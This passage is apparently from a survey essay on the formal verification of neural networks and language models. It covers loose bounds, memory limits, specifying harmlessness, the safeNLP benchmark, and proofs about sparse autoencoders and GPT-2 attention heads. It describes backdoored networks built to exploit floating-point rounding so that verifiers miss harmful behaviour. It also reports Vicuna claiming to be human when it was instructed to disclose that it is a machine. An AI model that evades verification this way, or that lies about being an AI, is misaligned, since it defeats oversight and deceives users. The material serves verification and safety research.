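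Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. The plane q − k + 1 is a valid upper bound on their product, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the product is −1. The plane k − q + 1 is exact at that corner but 4 too high at the opposite one. If a verifier could use whichever plane is lower at each point, the error would never exceed 1, but the bound would no longer be a single plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* explains that carrying both planes forward would make the number of planes grow exponentially from one operation to the next.

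The errors then add up across the list. Suppose q and k are lists of 64 numbers, a common length, and each entry of q and the matching entry of k are copies of the same number x. Every product is x², which cannot be negative, so the lowest possible score is 0. Interval arithmetic does not track that the two factors are equal. If each x lies between −1 and 1, it allows every product to be −1, and dividing their sum by 8, the square root of 64, gives a lower bound of −8 on the score. Softmax uses the exponential of the score, so the lower bound on that exponential is e⁻⁸ instead of 1, almost 3,000 times too small. If each x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the lower bound on the score is −0.08 and the bound on the exponential is only about 8% too small. Making the input region ten times narrower makes the error in the score a hundred times smaller. This helps explain how verifiers can prove that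 a transformer is robust to slight changes in a sentence but prove nothing about large ones.

The errors compound with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds these two results together. The final value is always twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. If 24 layers in a row each compute the sum and difference of their two inputs, each pair of layers doubles the true range, but interval arithmetic quadruples it. After 24 layers, the computed range is 4,096 times as wide as the true one.

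Better methods keep track of such dependencies, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments show how much this matters. They bounded the outputs of digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer using CROWN, which expresses its bounds in terms of the original input, and then using a version that replaced some of the intermediate bounds with plain intervals. For the competition's classifier with two hidden layers, the results agreed to within a ten-millionth. With four layers they differed by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792. CROWN's own bounds are not exact, so these differences measure only the extra looseness from the intervals.

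A cruder way to bound a whole model is to compute a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. One can get this constant by multiplying the limits for the separate layers, but according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, the result becomes more pessimistic with each layer. Training a model to have a small constant also makes its attention less selective and reduces its accuracy, and the resulting certificates still cover only tiny regions.

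Researchers have recently made the bounds for attention considerably tighter. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* starts from the two planes described above and notes that a ReLU can express the lower of them. If the planes are u and v, then

min(u, v) = u − ReLU(u − v).

This lets a verifier reuse the many good straight-line bounds for ReLU. One version of the method chooses between the planes with a simple rule, while the other searches for the combination that most helps the proof and stops as soon as the proof succeeds. In tests on 1,400 robustness problems for ten sentiment classifiers, up to the compact language encoder TinyBERT, the new bounds were more precise than those of Shi and colleagues on most problems and took an acceptable amount of time to compute.

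Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also replaced fixed planes with adjustable ones. They compared their method with one that researchers had considered optimal because it minimised a kind of average gap between the bound and the product. The new method verified many problems that earlier ones could not, and its advantage in tightness grew with network depth. The plane with the smallest average gap is evidently not always the best one for a particular proof.

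So some of the looseness came from the methods rather than from transformers themselves, and nobody has proved how much of the rest is unavoidable for a trained language model. For now, loose bounds are a good reason to expect failure on large input regions and deep models, but a much weaker reason to expect it on a narrow region or a few layers.

### Too little memory and time

Verifying a network takes far more memory than running it. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN stores the weights, the coefficients of its linear bounds and adjustable slopes, normally all on one GPU. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large models to split this memory load across two GPUs.

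Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficients. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut the peak memory on each processor almost exactly in half, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, computing the intermediate bounds properly would have required a lot of communication between the processors, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals there instead, which caused the errors of up to 792.

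The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the weights and reassembles them one layer at a time, as the calculation reaches each layer. The bounds are identical to the last bit. The technique reduced peak memory on wide networks by 34 to 39%.

Once branch and bound was running, however, splitting the weights saved no memory. The verifier tunes a slope for each neuron to tighten the bounds, and it needs separate slopes for each case in a batch. For one digit classifier, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, while the weights took up only about 1.5 megabytes. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin raised the number of cases per batch from 512 to 4,096, peak memory rose from 212 to 1,537 megabytes. A user short of memory can therefore process fewer cases at once and wait longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recommend splitting the slopes among processors as well.

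Transformers are also difficult to verify because the verifier's memory use grows with the length of the prompt, even though the model stays the same size. A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, but the verifier has to bound the intermediate values at each position separately. One of the competition's tiny vision transformers has only 0.3 megabytes of weights, and verifying it with branch and bound took about a gigabyte of memory on each processor.

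An experiment with two processors is weak evidence about the limits of hardware, since companies train large models on many thousands. More hardware would let a verifier handle larger networks and more cases, but it would not tighten any single bound. The extra capacity is useless if the number of cases grows exponentially or the bounds are far too loose to begin with.

Some researchers nevertheless put the limit at a definite size. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of malicious behaviour that attackers hide in the structure of a network, states that beyond roughly 10 million parameters, verifiers either run out of time or over-approximate too much, which leaves all current language models "effectively unverifiable". But elsewhere the survey credits verifiers with promising guarantees for networks of tens of millions of parameters.

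Vorobyov and Ilyushin's results contradict the lower figure. One of their test networks is an image classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights, or about 24 million parameters if each takes four bytes. α,β-CROWN proved the required property without splitting the problem into cases. For the digit classifier, with about one sixtieth as many weights, the verifier had worked through 49,888 cases when the experiment ended after a planned ten rounds. The two networks had different specifications, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The competition's teams also voted a network with 138 million parameters into the regular track, presumably because they expected to make some progress on it.

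The properties proved for these larger networks are narrow and mostly concern small changes to one image at a time. Although proofs are possible beyond 10 million parameters, Childress and colleagues' conclusion about language models still fairly describes current tools. Even for GPT-2, the proved results mentioned so far cover only individual layers.

### Too many possible inputs

A 50,000-token vocabulary allows roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Trying them all at a billion prompts a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, the number of possibilities has 4,699 digits.

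A verifier that can only query the model may still have to try every prompt. Suppose it has tested all but one and found no violation. Two models could give identical answers to every prompt tested, while one of them behaves badly on the remaining prompt. The verifier can't tell these models apart, so if it declares the property proved, it will be wrong about one of them. Better hardware or cleverer prompting will not get around this problem.

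But it applies only to verifiers that do not look inside the model. A large number of inputs is not in itself an obstacle to a verifier that analyses the weights. For example, if each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32 by 32 pixel picture can stay the same or move up or down by one step, about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ pictures are possible. That is far more than the number of ten-token prompts, yet bound propagation covers all of them in a single calculation. Bonaert and colleagues' proofs about synonym replacement show that something similar is possible for text.

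Prompts are harder to handle than pictures because different tokens generally aren't close together in the model's internal representation. A verifier could enclose the representations of all 50,000 tokens in one region, but the region would be so wide that the bounds would probably be useless. In practice, a large input space is a problem for this kind of verifier mainly because it makes the bounds loose.

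The input set can also have a structure that a verifier can exploit. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that verification is tractable only if a compact rule describes the allowed inputs, such as a template with a few blanks. It proposes to approximate a one-layer language model with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads a text and assigns the text a number. Algorithms for analysing such machines already exist. But building the automaton requires a table of the model's outputs for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Without a way to choose a small part of this table, the method runs into the same combinatorial explosion it is meant to avoid.

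There are therefore too many inputs for a verifier that only queries the model to guarantee the model's behavior on every prompt. The number of inputs does not rule out proofs that use the weights, or claims about how often a model fails.

### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Floating-point arithmetic keeps only a limited number of significant digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In a common 64-bit format with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 cannot be represented and is rounded to 2⁵³. Computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The number of bits also matters, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

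Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used these effects to make verifiers give wrong results. They added a neuron to a digit classifier that performs a sum like the ones above. The result depends on how the computer does its arithmetic, and it switches the network between normal and harmful behaviour. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version, run on a graphics processor, got almost everything wrong when it received images one at a time but worked normally with batches of ten.

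Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them missed harmful behaviour that appeared only at a different precision from the one the verifier used. They also missed a backdoor that depended on a rare order of addition, although none of the study's eight computing environments triggered it. They all caught the version that reacted to batch size.

These networks were deliberately built to mislead verifiers, and rounding errors will usually be small in an honestly trained network. If a proof shows that the correct class wins by a clear margin, and rounding can be shown never to change the scores enough to erase that margin, the conclusion also holds for the running network. But networks without backdoors can be exploited too. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown how to construct images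 that use rounding errors to contradict a verifier's guarantee.

Szász and colleagues also prove that the bounds from interval bound propagation hold for the deployed network if the computer always performs the same operations in the same order and the propagation matches that order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. A network can also avoid floating-point numbers, for example by using fixed-point arithmetic, which makes the rounding error easier to bound.

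The hardness results for transformers depend on a similar assumption. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their claims about fixed-precision transformers hold only if the order of operations is fixed, because otherwise some proof steps may fail.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a proof about real numbers is irrelevant to the running system is therefore too strong. Such a proof is conditional, and how hard the condition is to meet depends on the system. An aircraft controller can run on one known processor that always adds numbers in the same order. A language-model service usually processes many users' requests together on parallel hardware, and the order of additions can change with batch size. Its operator could enforce a fixed order, which would probably slow the service somewhat, but a certificate for the model would have to list the fixed order among its assumptions.

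## What property a certificate would have to state

Even if computing power were unlimited and a verifier could settle any precise question about a language model's weights, someone would still have to write the question. People most want a chatbot to be harmless and honest, but nobody has turned either word into a formula over tokens or internal values that others accept as capturing the idea.

### From "harmless" to a formula

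No single author sets out the whole argument, so it is reconstructed here, mainly from Hatfield-Dodds's talk, Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay and the research programme for "verified AI" that Seshia and colleagues proposed. Seshia and colleagues want more formal verification of AI, but they list specification among five main obstacles to it.

A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a precisely stated property. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: the properties that should always or never hold, a specification of what the system does, the implementation, and reality. A proof can connect the specification to the implementation, but it cannot establish that the specification matches what people wanted or that the world behaves as the specification assumes.

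Whether a chatbot behaves as people want depends on how its text affects readers. Dickson's example is a certificate that a chatbot's answers will not misinform anyone. An answer could end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, so the developer can't know in advance whose beliefs to consider. True statements can also mislead, as can genuine photographs shown out of context. The same tokens may therefore be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, but a formula defined only over tokens gives the same result for both.

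Several substitutes for a definition of harm exist, but each is incomplete. Seshia and colleagues point out that in machine learning a finite set of labelled examples is often the only specification, whereas a proof needs a criterion that covers every possible input. Developers also write principles for a model to follow, as Anthropic does in Constitutional AI. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) objects that such principles have no formal meaning, so they may conflict with each other and nobody can prove that a model complies with any of them.

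A second neural network could act as the judge. Its weights define an exact function, so "the judge accepts every response" is an exact formula, and Wadhwa and colleagues use a fixed checking program in much this way. But a harmful response that the judge wrongly accepts would also satisfy the formula. Similarly, researchers might find a pattern in a model's internal values that usually accompanies honest answers and prove that the pattern is always present, but its connection with honesty would still rest on experiments. Exact formulas are therefore easy to find, but researchers lack a good reason to believe that any of them picks out the harmless responses and no others.

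*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* would put the missing information into a model of the world, so that a verifier could work out the consequences of an output. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would prefer that researchers spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dickson makes a similar complaint in more detail, though unlimited computing would answer part of it. He notes that in 2022 researchers could simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A big enough computer could handle the extra cells, but the simulation would still need measurements to start from, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Someone would also still have to decide which outcomes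 count as harm.

### The replies to Dickson

In much of his reply to Dickson, Steve Omohundro, who wrote one of the criticised papers with Max Tegmark, argues for proving an easier property. Their paper discusses machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds understood it to require a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro instead proposes that the machine make a sequence only if it carries a digital signature from a body that has approved it. The proof would show that nobody could get around this check. Whether a sequence is signed can be defined exactly, and people would still decide what is harmful. Another reader also objected that Dickson had attacked an impossible version of the idea, since proving that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body.

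This is a good answer for DNA, but it doesn't carry over well to chatbots. A committee can examine a sequence before a laboratory orders it, but it can't approve every response in a conversation. People would have little reason to use a chatbot limited to approved responses, even though it would be safe.

Omohundro also notes that engineers have detailed rules for building bridges, and argues that a proof that a design follows them would be valuable even though the rules don't define safety. One reader answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and still build in a fault. This objection seems stronger for AI than for bridges, because training a model until it satisfies a written rule is a search for anything that satisfies the rule, including behaviour that defeats its purpose.

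The reader who found the proposals unrealistic gave an example from ordinary software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to see how anyone would even state that the program never triggers an unknown bug in another company's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests, because that property concerns everything the program might affect.

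Another reply was that a specification can allow a small probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Dickson answered that a guarantee with 50% confidence would probably need almost as detailed a model as one with nearly 100%. Whether or not Dickson is right about the modelling, one still has to define harm before assigning it a probability.

### What safeNLP proves

Researchers did write a specification about meaning for safeNLP, the competition's one language benchmark, which is based on *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025). Its two tasks are to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a machine, which laws require the chatbot to disclose, and to recognise medical questions. For the first task, the data are 6,800 questions from the R-U-A-Robot collection. Of these, 2,720 call for disclosure, 3,400 do not, and 680 are ambiguous. Casadio and colleagues count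 the ambiguous ones as calling for disclosure, to be on the safe side.

For each question that calls for disclosure, software produces variants by adding typing errors, repeating or deleting words, and asking the language model Vicuna to rephrase it. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a list of numbers called its embedding, which the benchmark treats as a point with 30 coordinates. The input set is the smallest box that contains all these points. If E(sᵢ) is the embedding of variant sᵢ, then along coordinate j the box runs from

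aⱼ = minᵢ E(sᵢ)ⱼ to bⱼ = maxᵢ E(sᵢ)ⱼ,

and the verifier has to decide whether

for all v: if aⱼ ≤ vⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every j from 1 to 30, then N(v) = "positive",

where N is the small classifier. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark has 1,080 such specifications, with 20 seconds for each.

The formula is about v, a list of 30 numbers, and contains no sentences. Most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, because the box has infinitely many points and there are only finitely many sentences up to a given length. For example, if there were only two coordinates and two variants, at (0, 1) and (1, 0), their box would be a square that also includes the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), where there is no variant. With 30 coordinates, a box has more than a billion corners. Casadio and colleagues contrast this with images, where every point is a valid picture. So when a verifier finds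 a counterexample in one of these boxes, there may be no question a user could type that would produce it.

A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is a machine. If the embedding of the second sentence lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get it wrong. Even people found it hard to say which variants were acceptable. Two annotators who checked 290 of them judged that about 88% and 85% kept the original label, but their agreement on individual cases was poor.

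Such errors seem to be rare in the finished boxes. Casadio and colleagues searched them for sentences known to belong to the other class and found some in at most 0.09% of the boxes, all in the robot questions. They could only find errors among the sentences they tried.

Coverage is a bigger problem. Up to 99.6% of tiny cubes around single sentences could be verified, but such a cube might contain no sentence except the one at its centre. *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, remarks that such a proof gives no more assurance than measuring the classifier's accuracy. Cubes ten times as wide contained up to 48% of a set of new variants, but the verifier could prove the property for at most about 5% of the cubes. Boxes built from variants gave a better compromise, and training the classifier on the boxes improved it further. With the best classifier, the verified boxes contained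 70.6% of the medical variants and 21.65% of the robot ones. The proofs establish nothing about the remaining robot variants, nearly four fifths of the total, even though these came from the same kinds of generator that shaped the boxes, and real users' sentences would probably stray further from the boxes.

The proof also leaves out Sentence-BERT. *ANTONIO* says that ideally one would verify the embedding model and the classifier together, but that the effort has to go into the classifier. This omission is serious. Once we have a sentence, we can compute its embedding and check that it lies in a verified box, but we could just as easily run the classifier. The proof is useful for questions that nobody has asked yet, and only an analysis of the embedding model could establish with certainty which of those will fall in the box.

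Part of the trouble with safeNLP therefore comes from the limits of current verifiers. Bonaert and colleagues' proofs about synonyms start from words, so their input set is a definite list of sentences, even though the verifier encloses that list in a larger shape. If verifiers could handle Sentence-BERT, the specification for safeNLP could also list sentences, though someone would still have to decide which sentences ask whether the speaker is a machine.

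### Properties narrow enough to state

A certificate doesn't have to mention harm to be useful. One candidate is that a model never outputs a given string, such as a password. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) uses the traditional definition of a safety property, which is that some bad thing never happens, so that a finite part of a run is enough to refute it. For a program P it writes this as

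for all x and s: not Viol(P, x, s),

where x is an input, s is a number of steps and Viol means that the violation has occurred. (Π₁ is a logician's label for statements of this "for all" form.) If the violation is that the password has appeared in the output, there is nothing left to interpret.

Even so, the specification has to be written carefully. A language model's final softmax gives every token a probability above zero, at least in exact arithmetic. If the software picks tokens at random from the full distribution, any model can produce any string, however rarely, and the property is false. The specification has to state how the software picks tokens, for example that it always takes the most probable one, or else set an upper limit on the probability of the string. It also has to define whether the password counts when spelled backwards. If only the exact string matters, a few lines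 of ordinary code can block it from the output, without any proof about the model.

Disclosure is harder to specify because, although the required answer can be a fixed sentence, the questions that call for it have no clear boundary. One way to draw a boundary is to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences, and prove the property for everything it generates. R-U-A-Robot already used a grammar for part of its collection. Casadio and colleagues propose having the verified classifier send the questions it recognises to a scripted system. When they instead instructed Vicuna to give a fixed reply to such questions, it did so for only 58% of them, and it answered at least five times that it was human. Vicuna is a small model from 2023 and current ones would surely do better, but legally required disclosure is still a good example of a narrow property that someone might want proved.

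Dolcetti and colleagues agree that the properties of generative models are harder to identify, define and formalise than those of classifiers. They suggest, among other things, proving that a model does not plagiarise and that its developers did not train it on copyrighted material. A ban on reproducing long passages from a listed set of books could be stated exactly as a property of the output. But a specification over inputs and outputs can't express where the training data came from, because that is a fact about the past. *Lumos* provides a programming language for specifying systems built on language models, which should at least save researchers from starting afresh with each property.

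Models that act through software tools may be easier to specify than models that only talk. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system first. Nobody can define a pedestrian exactly, but engineers can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object, and then work out what its vision network has to get right. Conversation has no obvious equivalent of distance, but a tool call has a definite form, so an engineer can require, say, that an agent never deletes a file before the user has confirmed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, has become the main specification language for agents' plans. It also warns that proofs about a plan give false assurance if the formal description of the actions is wrong.

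No list of such properties can guarantee that a model is harmless, just as the aircraft controller's properties don't guarantee safe flight. Researchers have still found the controller's properties worth proving for almost a decade.

### Whether code and controllers escape the objection

The specification objection applies to any attempt to prove that a system is harmless on every input, whether or not the proof uses internals. Statistical methods have an advantage here because an evaluator who samples a thousand responses can ask people to judge each one, and needs no formula. A proof about every possible response can't rely on people to judge each one, because nobody can read them all.

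Code needs specifications too, and they can fail to capture what the author meant (Amster, 2026, *claimcheck*). *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) finds that the usual verification tools give little help in checking whether a specification matches that intent. Code has the same kind of problem, but it is often smaller because programmers can pick a component whose job has a short description.

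It is smaller again for many controllers, whose inputs are physical quantities. The competition's cersyve benchmark has nine control tasks, each with two to six variables describing a machine's state. The verifier must show, across the whole range of states, that every state the network marks as safe respects the stated limits and leads only to other states marked as safe. Three tools settled every problem in the benchmark in 2026. The theorem still depends on equations for how the machine moves. Casadio and colleagues add that a controller also has a gap between a physical quantity, such as speed, and the rescaled number that the network receives. Dickson gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which engineers verified would not fail because of its own bugs. By one estimate, though, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission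 fails.

The difficulty of specification thus depends mostly on the task. Harmlessness in open conversation would be as hard to specify for a hand-written program as for a language model, and it would be easy to specify a language model that only had to return a valid date. In practice, people do mostly use learned models for the tasks that are hard to specify because, as Bollig said of pictures of dogs, they would have less need of a network if they could define the task exactly.

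Internals add a separate difficulty only when the property is about internal values and someone has to show what those values mean. Some properties of internal values don't require this. For example, Ladner and Althoff give a limit on how far a readable stand-in can differ from a layer of GPT-2. This limit is an exact statement about numbers and can be stated without defining harm or honesty.

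## What has been proved about parts of language models

Proofs about parts of language models are the best evidence against the claim that the models' internals are beyond the reach of formal verification. In 2026, researchers bounded the error of the readable stand-ins used to interpret models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Others certified where some of GPT-2's attention heads attend, and verified a small mechanism inside a rebuilt model of GPT-2's size. These results differ considerably in how much they prove, and none is a proof about a whole language model.

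### How far a readable stand-in can be wrong

Researchers use stand-ins because a single neuron in a language model is usually thought to respond to several unrelated things. A stand-in has many more neurons, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

Ladner and Althoff study two common kinds of stand-in. A sparse autoencoder takes the list h of internal values for one token at one point in the model, computes a much longer list of features, and tries to rebuild h from them:

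SAE(h) = D φ(E h + e) + d ≈ h,

where E and D are tables of weights, e and d are biases, and φ is a function such as ReLU that sets most features to zero. In GPT-2, h has 768 numbers and the autoencoder has 24,576 features. A transcoder has the same form, but it imitates the output of the small neural network in one of the model's blocks instead of rebuilding its own input.

A safety auditor who reads features relies on the stand-in matching the model. Ladner and Althoff show how this can go wrong, using a request to Gemma 2 2B about how to culture a sample with equipment bought online. Four of the eight most active features on the word "culture" had biology-related labels, such as mould growth and molecular biology. They then searched the region of internal values spanned by the request and variants with one word replaced by a synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone", and found a point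 where none of the four features was still in the top eight. An auditor would have seen no sign of biology there. But as with the boxes in safeNLP, there may be no sentence that produces this point.

They ran similar attacks on five models. The autoencoder for GPT-2 did worst. In its weakest layer, only about 8 or 9 of the top 20 features survived when the region allowed one synonym, and about 2 survived when it allowed a full rephrasing. GPT-2's transcoder kept about 16 of 20 in the one-synonym case.

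An attack finds one bad point, whereas a proof has to cover all of them. To get a proof, Ladner and Althoff run the original part M and its stand-in T side by side on the same input and subtract one output from the other. The result is itself a neural network, the difference network, so an ordinary verifier can bound it. The property is

for all h in B: every entry of M(h) − T(h) lies between −δ and δ,

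where B is a box of internal values. They build the box by running the model on a sentence and its rewordings, recording the values at one chosen word, and taking the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then searches for the smallest δ it can prove, while an attack looks for the largest error it can find. The true worst error lies between the two numbers.

Because both parts receive the same h, much of what they have in common cancels out, and the bound is tighter than if the verifier had enclosed each output separately. The calculation also needs little memory. All the features sit in a single nonlinear layer between two linear ones, so the verifier can fold them into a 768-by-768 table of numbers and never has to store a set with 24,576 dimensions. Ladner and Althoff ran everything on a laptop with a 16-gigabyte graphics processor, and a typical proof for one sentence and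 one layer took 1.4 minutes. They used the proof checker Lean to confirm the steps they had added to the verifier.

Each proof concerns one layer, so the number of layers in the model hardly matters. The proofs give bounds for autoencoders at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, and of three other models with more than a billion parameters each. The autoencoder for one layer of Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 features and over 500 million weights, several times as many weights as the largest network in VNN-COMP.

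When one word was replaced with a synonym, the median proved upper bound on the error at layer 1 was 0.225, and the median error found by attack was 0.055. For full rephrasings, the figures were 1.935 and 0.187.

This is further evidence against a simple limit on network size, although a network with one hidden layer is easy in other respects. For an autoencoder, however, the difference is h − SAE(h), which contains none of the language model's weights, so the model affects the proof only through the box. Computing the transcoder bounds, which Ladner and Althoff report for GPT-2, does involve analysing part of the model itself.

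Researchers have proved that an autoencoder's error at layer 1 of GPT-2 stays below 1, which is about the size of the change that rewording a sentence makes to the model's internal values. The proven limit rises in later layers, to a level at which they doubt that the features still mean much. Loose bounds explain only part of this rise, because the errors found by adversarial attacks also rise.

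### Retraining the stand-in

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoders to make them easier to verify. Ordinary training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding h accurately from few features. Their set-based training adds a penalty on the size of the set that the verifier computes for a box of inputs. Researchers first used this idea to train whole networks for certification.

At layer 6 of GPT-2, this retraining cut the proved limit on the error by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features on unaltered sentences from 74 to 14, which should make the autoencoder easier to read. But the median limit was still about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 870. The median box extends at most about 0.7 from its centre in any direction, so the proof still allows errors far larger than any difference between the rewordings.

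A further experiment helps to explain what the retraining does. It used boxes of the same radius for every sentence, again at layer 6.

| Radius of the box | Median proved limit, original autoencoder | Median proved limit, after set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining made the limit almost three times as large in the smallest boxes. The retrained autoencoder seems to copy the original sentence's values less accurately, but its error grows more slowly as the box gets wider. The 90% improvement therefore applies to the boxes built from rewordings, but not to very small ones.

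An auditor cares more about whether the same features stay active. To prove that a feature stays in the top 20, the verifier computes the range of values that each feature can take in the box. The proof succeeds if fewer than 20 other features can reach that feature's lowest value. Even after retraining, it succeeded for only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features. More of them may in fact stay in the top 20, because the test assumes that all the other features could reach their highest values at once.

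Ladner and Althoff think the cause is largely the language model. GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the variants with one word replaced by a synonym, and if the model's computation changes, a faithful stand-in's features should change too. That is plausible, but an auditor would still see a different set of features after a harmless rewording. They also point out that a faithful stand-in may have too few features to represent something unsafe.

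### Where an attention head looks

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the model's own attention rather than a stand-in for it. Researchers often label an attention head by looking at which tokens it attends to in some examples. Zhang's group asks whether the label still holds if each number in the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, changes by up to ε. They mainly ask whether a given head, at a given position in the text, still gives the most weight to the same token.

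Constrained polynomial zonotopes enclose the possible values. Like ordinary zonotopes, they describe a set through variables that different values share, but these variables can also be multiplied together, so the products in an attention score don't have to be replaced with planes. The shapes can also include equations, such as the one that makes a head's attention weights add up to 1.

A proof can depend on the fact that a head's attention weights sum to 1. In an invented example, a head gives token A a weight between 0.40 and 0.80, token B between 0.10 and 0.42, and token C between 0.05 and 0.10. The ranges alone allow B to get 0.42 while A gets 0.40, so they don't prove that A gets the most weight. But because the weights sum to 1, and B and C together get at most 0.52, A always gets at least 0.48, which is more than B or C can get.

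For GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues tested 480 cases (12 heads and 8 positions in each of 5 inputs) with ε = 0.001. In the first attention layer, they certified 70.2% of the cases. An attack broke 27.3%, so no correct method could have certified more than 72.7%.

In the second layer, which they call layer 1, they certified 47.9% of the 480 cases, while an unoptimised version of the older method CROWN certified only one (0.2%). CROWN is a weak baseline here, since plain interval arithmetic certified 26.9%. Zhang and colleagues explain that CROWN bounds each of the 64 products in an attention score separately, so it doesn't account for the way the products partly cancel out.

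The 47.9% figure also isn't fully proved. To reach the second layer, the method replaces everything before that layer with a linear approximation around the actual input, and it needs a limit on the approximation's error anywhere in the box. Zhang and colleagues estimate this limit by sampling 30 points in a space of 6,144 dimensions and enlarging the result. If the error is much larger at a point they did not sample, a certificate could be false.

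A formula gives a limit on the error without sampling, but the limit is far too loose to replace the sampled estimate. On a small four-layer test model, it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. For the last layer, it allowed errors of 125 or more in values that normalisation keeps between about −2.6 and 2.6 before a learned rescaling.

Zhang and colleagues' test of whether a head keeps at least a fifth of its attention on a chosen token casts doubt on some of the first-layer certificates. In GPT-2's first layer, they report certifying this in 95.4% of cases, although only 89.0% survived the attack. A sound method cannot certify a case that an attack has broken, so either about 30 of the 480 certificates are wrong or the two percentages measure different things. With ε = 0.005 the conflict is much larger, at 85.4% against 44.8%. They present the higher figure as a strength of their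 method. The first-layer results about the most-attended token use a separate formula and show no such conflict.

The perturbations are also very small. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, another small language model. The two closest tokens in its vocabulary are 0.030 apart, and a typical token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. If GPT-2's tokens are spaced similarly, a box with ε = 0.001 around a sentence contains no other sentence. The certificate would then protect against someone who can alter the embeddings directly, but it wouldn't cover any other sentence a user could type. In one experiment on BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues did use a region that spans five paraphrases, and they still certified between 43% and 57% of cases for one of the two heads in the first layer.

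Certificates of this kind can still be informative. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that look back from a repeated name to its first occurrence. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, the first head did so in all 60 and the second in 36. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified the first head on all 60 sentences and the second on only one. Failing to certify a head doesn't prove that it is unstable, but the certification of the first head established something that no number of examples could have.

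### Proofs that use an explanation

The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues (2024) are about the toy transformers mentioned earlier, which pick the largest number from a list. Running such a model on every possible list would show its exact accuracy, but there are about 16.8 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and each number added to the list multiplies that total by 64.

Once someone has worked out that the attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies whatever it attends to into the output, a proof can go through every possible combination of largest number, smaller number and last number in the list. For each combination, it bounds how much attention the smaller number could take from the largest and checks whether the right answer still gets the highest score. There are at most 64³ combinations, about 262,000, however long the list is. But the worst cases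 for different smaller numbers may never occur together, so the proved accuracy can be well below the real one.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 of these toy models. The main obstacle to proofs about larger models was unstructured error. A trained model's weights never match an explanation exactly, and the differences look like noise. A person explaining the model can ignore the noise, but a proof has to account for its worst possible effect at every step, and these worst-case errors compound.

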